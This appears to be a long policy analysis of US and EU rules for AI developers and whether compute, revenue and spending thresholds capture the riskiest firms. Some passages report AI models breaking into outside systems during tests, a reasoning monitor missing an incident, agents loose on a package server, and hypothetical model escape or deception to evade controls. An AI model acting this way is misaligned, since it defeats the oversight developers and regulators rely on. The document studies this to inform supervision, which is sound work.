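An examiner who judges a company by its procedures may also miss what its models do. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month to look for flaws, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By early summer most of the teams involved had met the targets for this work. An examiner who visited in June would have found an impressive programme, even though Claude models had by then broken into outside systems in at least two tests without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

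The objection is strongest against supervision that consists of reading policies. Officials who can demand any internal record could look for incidents directly. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and found the first three incidents within a day. An examiner could have asked for the same search months earlier, but would have had to think of it, and the search missed the January case.

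Records also have limits. When Anthropic later tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A human examiner who relied on the same text might have made the same mistake. A firm's supervisor therefore also needs the power to test its models, or to send in someone who can. Anthropic has given METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, something like this access for an investigation of the four incidents. METR can read test records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. A bank supervisor has similar access by law, but METR has it under an eight-week agreement that can be extended only with Anthropic's consent.

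## How do current AI laws and bills combine the units?

American legislators have mostly used two thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue, to decide which AI developers to cover. Because compute is measured per model and revenue per firm, most of the recent laws and bills combine the two units. Oddly, this leaves Developer B, which has one powerful model and no income, with very few duties under any of them, and Developer C, whose model anyone can download, with none outside Europe.

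### Four kinds of threshold

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), distinguishes four kinds of threshold. Developer-level thresholds use a feature of the company, such as its number of employees. Cost-level thresholds use the resources that went into a model, usually compute. Model-level thresholds use the model's performance in tests, and impact-level thresholds use the number of people who rely on it.

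The academics thought poorly of general measures of company size. A headcount test would exclude Developer B, which has 60 employees, and include any large retailer that trained a model for its own use. They considered compute the most attractive cost measure for now, but thought it worked best in combination with others. They found test results and real-world impact promising but hard to use in practice. Their criticism of company size applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger, because spending on AI research, unlike headcount, is specific to this industry.

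Impact is hard to use partly because developers publish so little about it. A 2024 index of developers' transparency gave them an average score of 15% for information about how people use their models, their lowest in any area. A developer that releases its model's weights may not know how widely the model is used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore suggests collecting figures from the companies that distribute models. A website that hosts models could report downloads, and a company that runs them for customers could report users or queries. A supervisor could then estimate how widely people use Developer C's model without asking C.

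### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 combines compute and revenue thresholds. The law covers developers that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A covered developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Center Forward (2026) lists the main duties as publishing risk assessments and safety disclosures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These duties differ in which developers they apply to and what they attach to.

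| Duty under SB 53 | Which developers | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | The firm |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | The firm's own use of its models |
| Publish a transparency report | All above 10²⁶ FLOP | Each new or substantially modified model it releases |
| Report serious safety incidents | All above 10²⁶ FLOP | Each incident involving such a model |
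| Protect whistleblowers | All above 10²⁶ FLOP | The firm's employees |

Developer B is above the compute line but has no revenue, so it doesn't count as a large developer. It has released nothing, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report. B uses its model only internally, but it doesn't have to summarise the risks of internal use either. It must report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

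That makes protecting employees unusually important at B, since hardly anyone else could tell the state what was going on there. The California academics had warned that many existing whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, whereas a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 goes further by protecting certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But relying on one of 60 employees to speak up gives the state much weaker oversight than an examiner with a right of entry would.

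The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used a different test, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this test with California's two thresholds. By the European Commission's figures, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.5 million hours of H100 chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, B's run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $220 million. The original act would therefore have given B the full set of duties, whereas the amended one treats B much as California does.

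The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's. It also creates an office for large developers inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Officials there could borrow methods from the department's bank and insurance supervisors, although most of the duties they will oversee still concern disclosure.

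Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 with the same two numbers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as showing an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The consensus has limits, though. A Republican bill in Utah, HB 286, added a product-based threshold to California's. Large developers would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

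### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a spending test. It has three tiers, and each tier includes the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model it releases; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
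| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; summarise the risks of internal use every three months; register and disclose its main owners |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

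Developer A, with $9 billion in revenue and $15 billion in spending over 36 months, is very large. Developer B has spent $2.5 billion, more than the $1 billion needed for the middle tier, but that tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue, and B has had none. B therefore stays in the bottom tier, where it would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish anything until it released a model.

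A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two main sponsors, says that tying coverage to large investments in AI spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. That reasonably justifies the spending test, but not the revenue test. The spending test already exempts small companies, since none of them spends $1 billion on AI development. In the middle tier, the revenue test only excludes developers that have spent at least $1 billion and earned no more than $50 million. These companies have rich investors and few customers, and there is no obvious reason to think their models are safer.

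A single $51 million contract could still move B into the middle tier quickly, because officials would apply the tests on the first day of every month. B would then have 90 days to publish a framework, assuming the act had been in force for at least a year. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if B began earning $100 million a month in January 2027, it would not count as large there until January 2028. The monthly test would partly prevent the kind of delay that troubled Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors.

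The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, which covers a developer that splits itself into several companies under common control. If a profitable parent controlled B, the parent's revenue would probably put B in the middle tier. The revenue of a company that held only a small stake in B would not count.

### Duties that depend on the model

The FRONTIER Act sorts firms into tiers, but most of its duties apply only to a firm's *frontier models*, those above 10²⁶ FLOP. The safety framework has to apply to each frontier model, and an incident is reportable only if it involves one. Suppose B's current model designs a successor that is more capable but needs only 2×10²⁵ FLOP. B would still be a frontier developer because of what it trained before, but if the successor escaped from B's control, B would have no clear duty to report the escape, because the successor would not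 be a frontier model.

Only Congress could lower the threshold to fix this. The under secretary of commerce in charge of the regime would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The bill requires the under secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting each threshold. Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the under secretary could not do so.

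The FRONTIER Act gives officials no power to extend the regime to a small model that turns out to be dangerous. By contrast, the European Commission can designate a model below its own compute threshold, and the European Central Bank can take over the supervision of a small bank. Raising thresholds will sometimes be right, and a power to raise but not lower them reassures companies that no future official will extend the regime to them by regulation.

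The incident rules are stronger because they apply in every tier and cover four kinds of incident, only one of which must involve harm. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of the model, and some cases in which the model deceives the developer to get around its controls. The fourth kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage.

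On 5 July 2026, OpenAI staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server that the company's agents used. If they had recognised this as a loss of control of a frontier model, OpenAI would have had to report it under the bill within 72 hours, by 8 July, three days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. But that period starts only when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened, and the people in charge did not understand what they had found. The bill also leaves "loss of control" undefined, so a developer could argue that an agent loose on an internal server was still under its control.

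### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The sponsors changed the trigger considerably between drafts. In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its main duties applied to developers that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. B would have had none of those duties.

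The July bill therefore covers more developers, but it subjects fewer of them to the most demanding check. The June draft required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the verifier would have judged both whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. For a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over 36 months, the June draft would have required a verifier to examine the adequacy of its safeguards every six months. The July bill would instead require an annual audit of whether the developer had kept its own promises, which a developer with weak promises could pass.

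The draft would also have protected employees who report dangers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no such protections, though it would let members of the public report incidents to the government confidentially.

Both versions would override some state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some developers would have lighter duties than they have now. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over 36 months counts as large in California but would fall into the FRONTIER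 Act's bottom tier. One that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over the same period does not count as large in California but would be above the Act's bottom tier.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the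 bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The revised version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. B does this kind of work, but if the requirements applied only to the large-developer tier, they would not cover B, for the same reason as before.

### Other ways to draw the line

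A lower compute threshold would cover C, but also many other companies. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover start-ups. At $2 a chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $11 million, which a start-up could afford after a good first round of investment. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $110 million. So Sacks is probably right about a threshold that stands alone, as the EU's largely does. His objection is much weaker if the 10²⁵ threshold is combined with a test of spending or users, which could exclude a start-up with 20 employees but still cover a company like C, with 40 million users.

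Replacing "and" with "or" would bring B under the rules. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested that transparency rules for frontier models might apply to developers with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. B would meet the spending test, having spent $1.2 billion last year, and C would meet the revenue test, with $150 million in revenue. Only companies below both thresholds would be exempt, which fits the aim of sparing start-ups better than the FRONTIER Act's wording does. The proposal would have covered Anthropic as well as its rivals, though a large company can bear the burden of such rules more easily than a small one.

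Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan deals more with what officials do after a developer is covered. Its quarterly disclosures on automated AI research would be the most useful of these proposals for understanding B, if the trigger did not depend on revenue.

The White House Accord of September 2026 has no numerical threshold. It names six companies and binds them only because they agreed to it. Listing companies by name has advantages, as the international list of systemically important banks shows, because nobody has to argue about FLOP or accounting rules. But officials add banks to that list without needing their consent. A voluntary list will tend to include companies that want to protect their reputation or their relationship with the government. A might well sign such an accord, but B would have much less reason to, because it has no customers and little public profile.

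### The three developers under each regime

The table also includes the EU's rules and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger. It assumes that A and C offer their models in the EU and do business in the relevant American states.

| Regime | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Full duties | Probably none | Full duties |
| California, SB 53 | Large: full duties | Incident reports and whistleblower protection | None |
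| New York's RAISE Act as amended; Illinois's SB 315 | Large | Covered, but not large | None |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Large | Outside the main duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Very large | Bottom tier: incident reports | None |
| $1bn annual spending trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| White House Accord | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs |

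C's row is all "none", although it has 40 million users and a model that it can't recall, because its largest training run, at 5×10²⁵ FLOP, is half the threshold that American legislators chose, and neither users nor open weights count towards any of these thresholds. C could cross the compute threshold without starting a new model, because the FRONTIER Act adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. If C used a little more than another 5×10²⁵ FLOP to improve the model, it would become a frontier developer. Even then it would stay in the bottom tier, because its AI spending over 36 months is $600 million.

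In any case, the bill would probably not cover the 300 small companies that build on C's weights. It defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself used to train a frontier model, and these companies use very little.

EU law covers C because its model is on the market, but leaves out B because its model is not. The spending trigger covers B because of its research spending, but can miss C because a good open model can be fairly cheap to make. Only A is covered by every regime that does not depend on its consent, so legislators who tested their drafts on companies like A would have found no gaps in coverage.

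### Which of these regimes supervise?

Among the regimes in force, the EU's comes closest to supervision, since the Commission can request information, evaluate models and restrict access to them. Under SB 53, large developers send California some information that the public does not see, but they choose how to assess the risks and what to put in the summary. State officials cannot use the law to inspect a company or delay a release. SB 53 is a disclosure law with penalties, as the New York and Illinois laws mostly are. The White House Accord gives officials no legal power over a company that withdraws from it.

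The FRONTIER Act would give officials much more access to developers in higher tiers. For B, officials would wait for incident reports. For a large developer, they would also get a copy of the yearly audit, from which the developer could redact trade secrets and security details. For a very large developer such as A, they could demand the verifier's unredacted report and the material behind it, and order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. That is close to a bank supervisor's access, although a private verifier would do most of the examining.

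The verifier would need a licence from the Commerce Department. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the verifier a strong reason to report weaknesses. But the bill would also weaken that incentive by protecting verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster and having developers pay their fees.

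Officials would have far less choice over what to do with the information. If a verifier recommended a correction, A would have 14 days to describe its response. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate, and A would have to include that opinion in a report to the Commerce Department. The bill would penalize A for failing to respond, but not for responding that it intends to do nothing. Commerce could write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, though the bill mentions such rules only in a list of rules about licensing verifiers.

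The main power to intervene is much more drastic. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order after a fresh finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access. Officials could, for example, stop a model from answering questions about software flaws and leave the rest of the product running. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This power would apply to every tier, so the secretary could stop B from using its model.

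The weakness of this arrangement is that the secretary would have the power to act in B's case but might never learn of a reason to. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk at A would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but B would have no verifier, no auditor and no regular reports.

Bank supervisors can set deadlines, limit growth or take many other steps between asking for a reply and shutting a business down, and they can do so long before a bank is about to fail. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools like these, so that it can push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

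The shortage of intermediate tools could become more serious if the emergency power displaced other powers. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would be the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to lawfully issue an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 if they relied on export control and did not cite that risk. But if a court decided that catastrophic risk was the real reason, they would have to meet the bill's standard. A bypass that gave attackers little they did not already have would be unlikely to meet it.

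## Do size and resources show how much risk an AI developer poses?

Most of these laws use money as well as compute to decide which developers deserve the closest attention. This approach borrows two assumptions from finance: that a bigger firm would do more harm if it failed, and that any firm big enough to be covered can afford close supervision. Both assumptions hold fairly well for OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are much less reliable for a rich laboratory with no customers or a small company that gives away a strong model.

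### Revenue, spending and staff

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about 5,300 employees at the end of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, and that its roughly 100 million paying users made up 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Developer A, with revenue of $5 billion a year, is much smaller than either company.

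Other companies whose main business is building models are much smaller. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that each of them was earning less than $1 billion a year on the latest figures. They include Mistral and the specialist Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

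Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, is the real company most like Developer B. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product and had published little more than a few hundred words on its website. Outsiders do not know how much compute it has used, so they cannot tell whether it has passed any of the thresholds in American law.

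Size is a good guide to some kinds of harm. OpenAI has more than two million business customers, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, and a flaw in its main product could reach all of them on the same day. An outage at Anthropic would also do more damage than one at a start-up, as customers found in June 2026 when the company had to switch off Fable 5. As with the failure of a large bank, these harms grow with the number of customers who depend on the firm. But the damage a stolen model can do doesn't depend on how many customers its developer had.

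Size is also harder to measure for an AI developer than for a bank. According to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion. Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, according to a leaked prospectus described in Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. At the start of autumn 2026, a supervisor who ranked developers by their 2025 revenue would therefore have treated OpenAI as nearly three times Anthropic's size, even though Anthropic was by then earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI.

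The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, OpenAI books only the share it receives, while Anthropic books the full price, as You and Bye explain. Suppose a developer sells $600 million of access this way and the cloud provider keeps 30%. Its revenue is $600 million by Anthropic's method, which is above California's $500 million threshold, but $420 million by OpenAI's, which is below it. Business Today reports that investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI overestimated its annual revenue by about $20 billion.

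Some developers belong to much larger groups. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026). If a supervisor ranked developers by total revenue, Meituan's food delivery sales would raise its position. Staff numbers are also hard to compare, because Epoch AI notes that Google employs people outside Google DeepMind in support roles that OpenAI has to fill itself. Assets, the usual measure of a bank's size, would be even less suitable, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI points out, and rent the rest from cloud companies.

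The largest developers can pay for supervision now. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI depends more on continued funding from its investors, since it spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, well above its revenue. A developer short of money might cut safety staff before cutting the researchers building its next model. A supervisor should therefore treat weak finances as a sign that trouble is more likely, as bank supervisors do, even though the developer's bankruptcy might itself harm few people.

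### Strong models from small developers

Only a rich company can keep developing frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion training its best model this year would need to spend $3.5 billion next year to keep pace.

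Matching last year's best model takes far less training compute than that model did. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates the training compute of some of the models in the index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 126 |
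| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP | 148 |

DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. On these estimates, Moonshot's model matched Grok 4 six months later with about a ninetieth of the compute. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on the last four scores overlap. But even if the figure for Grok 4 were ten times too high, Moonshot would still have used about a ninth of the compute. Both Chinese models also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European Commission would have to designate them individually before the duties for systemic risk applied.

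The difference in resources is enormous. OpenAI's data centres have about as much computing power as 1.7 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If all those chips could work on one training run at half their peak speed, which no real run could manage, they would need less than two hours to do as much computing as it took to train Kimi K2.5.

The same problem had arisen with spending a year earlier, when DeepSeek said it had trained its model for about $6 million (Fortune, 2026). That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so a newcomer could not have built the same model for $6 million. It is still a reason to be wary of spending thresholds, because even a training bill ten times larger would have been far below $1 billion.

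How long a supervisor has before an open model catches up depends on what researchers measure.

| Measured by | What they compared | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber capability, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
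| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's cyber estimate comes from its *Leading AI companies*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on about 110 results from 17 benchmarks. Its longer estimate deserves some weight because developers may have trained on public benchmark questions but are less likely to have seen private ones.

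News coverage can make the lag look shorter than it is. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink. But Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in cyber skills, which covers open models from any country, is still within Amodei's range.

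Even ten months gives a supervisor little time to respond. If examiners found a new hacking skill in Developer A's model in January, anyone might be able to download a model with the same skill by November, possibly as early as May.

Using a given capability also gets cheaper. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens of output to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December a newer one needed about 5 million. After allowing for the higher price of each token, Epoch AI calculated that the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. It estimated that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. A criminal who downloads an open model pays only this running cost, because someone else has paid to train it.

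Size therefore tells a supervisor who will probably reach a dangerous capability first, but little about who will have it a year later.

### Ranking the three invented developers

A supervisor could try to score developers as the Basel Committee scores banks, by taking each one's share of the total for each measure and averaging the shares. The table does this for the three invented developers, for illustration only. The measures have equal weight, and revenue and spending cover 36 months.

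| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 96.8% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Users | 92.6% | 0% | 7.4% |
| AI spending | 82.9% | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Training compute | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| **Average of all four** | **88.1%** | **7.5%** | **4.5%** |
| Revenue and users only | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Spending and compute only | 81.4% | 14.9% | 3.7% |

A ranks first whichever measures the supervisor uses. B ranks second on all four measures combined and on spending and compute, but C ranks second on revenue and users. B stays second overall unless revenue and users together carry more than about 68% of the weight.

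Data can't determine how much weight each measure should get, because there have been too few disasters to test the weights against. The choice depends on which harm the supervisor most wants to prevent. The number of users matters most for a fault that spreads through a product, while compute is a better indicator of what a thief could steal. The measures also omit other factors, such as whether a developer publishes its model weights. If the supervisor added a fifth measure for published model weights, C would have 100% of it, and its average would rise to 23.6% while B's fell to 6%.

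The scores are also a poor guide to how many examiners each developer needs. If the supervisor divided eight examiners in proportion to the averages, A would get seven and the other two would share one, who would probably learn little about either. The supervisor would do better to send a full team of four to A and another to B or C. It would then have to choose between B and C, so the small difference between their scores matters more than A's large lead.

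### Adding a rating for controls

These measures leave out how likely each developer is to cause harm, which depends partly on its controls. Suppose examiners rate controls from 1 (strong) to 4 (weak), and give A a 2, C a 3, and B a 4 because it has no separate security team. Multiplying each developer's rating by its average share gives 176 for A, 30 for B and 13 for C, so the second team goes to B. If B then hired good security staff and improved to a 2, while C slipped to a 4, B would score 15 and C 18, so the team would go to C.

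On this scale, A ranks first whatever the control ratings, which can affect only who comes second. Even with the best rating, 1, A would score 88, almost three times B's score with the worst rating. Multiplying by the rating also implies that a developer rated 4 is twice as likely to cause a disaster as one rated 2, and nobody has evidence for that. The Prudential Regulation Authority's practice of keeping the two judgements separate would suit AI better. A supervisor could then also consider that good controls at C protect only its next model.

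Outsiders already publish such ratings. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies against 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

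| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers applied the same standards to companies of any size, so the index is closer to a rating of controls than to an estimate of impact. It would not be sensible for a supervisor to set priorities by the index alone, which would put Mistral first, or by revenue alone, which would put Anthropic first. The large American developers mostly scored better, perhaps because they can afford safety teams, but the relationship between size and score is loose. Z.ai, a small Chinese developer, scored higher than xAI and about the same as Alibaba's cloud business.

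The index is of limited use to a supervisor for three reasons. First, it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and the institute has to assume that official reports are true. Second, it does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. Protecting the weights is the control that matters most at Developer B, and an examiner with legal powers could ask about it. Third, some indicators reward openness or agreement with the institute more than safety. A company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe.

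The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. It had ranked those two companies first and second. The disclosures show how little a good public record can reveal about a company's testing, though the ranking may still be right, since the other companies might have done worse under the same scrutiny. The index also omits Moonshot, and it leaves out Safe Superintelligence because it selects companies mainly for having released highly capable models. It would leave out B for the same reason.

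### What would supervision cost a developer?

Bank supervision gives a rough idea of what a team of AI supervisors would cost. The Federal Reserve's 2017 supervision budget was about $1.6 billion for roughly 3,700 supervisory staff, or about $430,000 each, including overheads. At that rate, a team of 20 would cost almost $9 million a year, or about $17 million if AI specialists cost twice as much.

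Anthropic earned that much about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. For the three invented developers, the same team would cost:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of last year's revenue | 0.3% | No revenue | 11% |
| Share of average yearly AI spending | 0.3% | 2% | 9% |

This supports the common complaint that the fixed costs of regulation favour large firms. Assigning smaller supervisory teams to smaller companies would only partly help. If AI supervision has the economies of scale that researchers found in banking, a developer a tenth the size of another would still need about a quarter as many supervisory hours. C would then bear a heavier burden for its size than A, even if the supervisor scaled its work down carefully.

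At the frontier, though, the complaint is weak. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. A newcomer competing at that level already needs billions of dollars, so another $17 million a year would hardly affect whether it enters the market. The complaint is much stronger for developers like C, which compete on price. Fortune describes a listed Chinese developer with revenue of just $106 million last year, and a full team would cost 16% of that. The same company's market value briefly exceeded $127 billion, however, so revenue can badly understate what a developer could afford.

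Delay could cost a large developer far more than examiners would. If a month's wait for approval cost Anthropic even 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $280 million, 16 times the yearly cost of the team. Large developers therefore have good reason to care more about how quickly a supervisor decides than about its fees.

Tiered duties protect small companies better than a blanket exemption for developers with little revenue. The Americans for Responsible Innovation plan could protect small companies while still covering B. It would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan would cover A, and it would cover B if B spent at least a twelfth of its $1.2 billion budget on training. It would not cover C, so C would pay nothing, but nobody would examine it.

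Fees could also depend on what developers spend. A levy on revenue would raise nothing from B, but a levy of 0.6% on average yearly AI spending would raise about $30 million from A, $5 million from B and $1.2 million from C, enough for two teams. A would provide more than four-fifths of the supervisor's income, so officials might hesitate to order anything that would shrink the supervisor's budget. The government could reduce this danger by setting the supervisor's budget separately and using the levy only to recover the cost.

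Money would not solve B's other problem, which is that it has only 60 employees. A team of 20 would mean one examiner for every three employees. If each examiner took up five hours of employees' time a week, B would lose the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 4% of its workforce, while Anthropic would lose about 0.05%. A team of four would suit B better, and could probably talk to everyone who worked there.

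### How many examiners would be enough?

If a supervisor gave each of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* a team of 20, it would need 180 people. The New York Fed had about that many people working on the twelve large firms it supervised in 2014, so the number is realistic for a rich country. AI agencies started with far fewer. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff, some of whom worked on research and industrial policy. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but no legal power to demand a developer's records. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models with their developers' cooperation. California's officials mostly receive reports, which takes far fewer people than inspecting companies.

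Supervising models would take more staff as the number of models grows. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants separate examinations in five areas of risk, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Nine developers with one model worth testing each would need 45 examinations per round. If an examination took four people three months, a round would occupy 45 examiners for a year. A developer with three frontier models would take more examiner time, though examiners could reuse some of the work.

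No agency could examine every deployment. An examiner who spent one day with each of OpenAI's two million business customers would need about 9,000 years. Visiting only the highest-paying customers would help, but Anthropic alone has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the past year. Spending one day with each would occupy 54 examiners for a year, so existing health and financial regulators would have to do most of this work.

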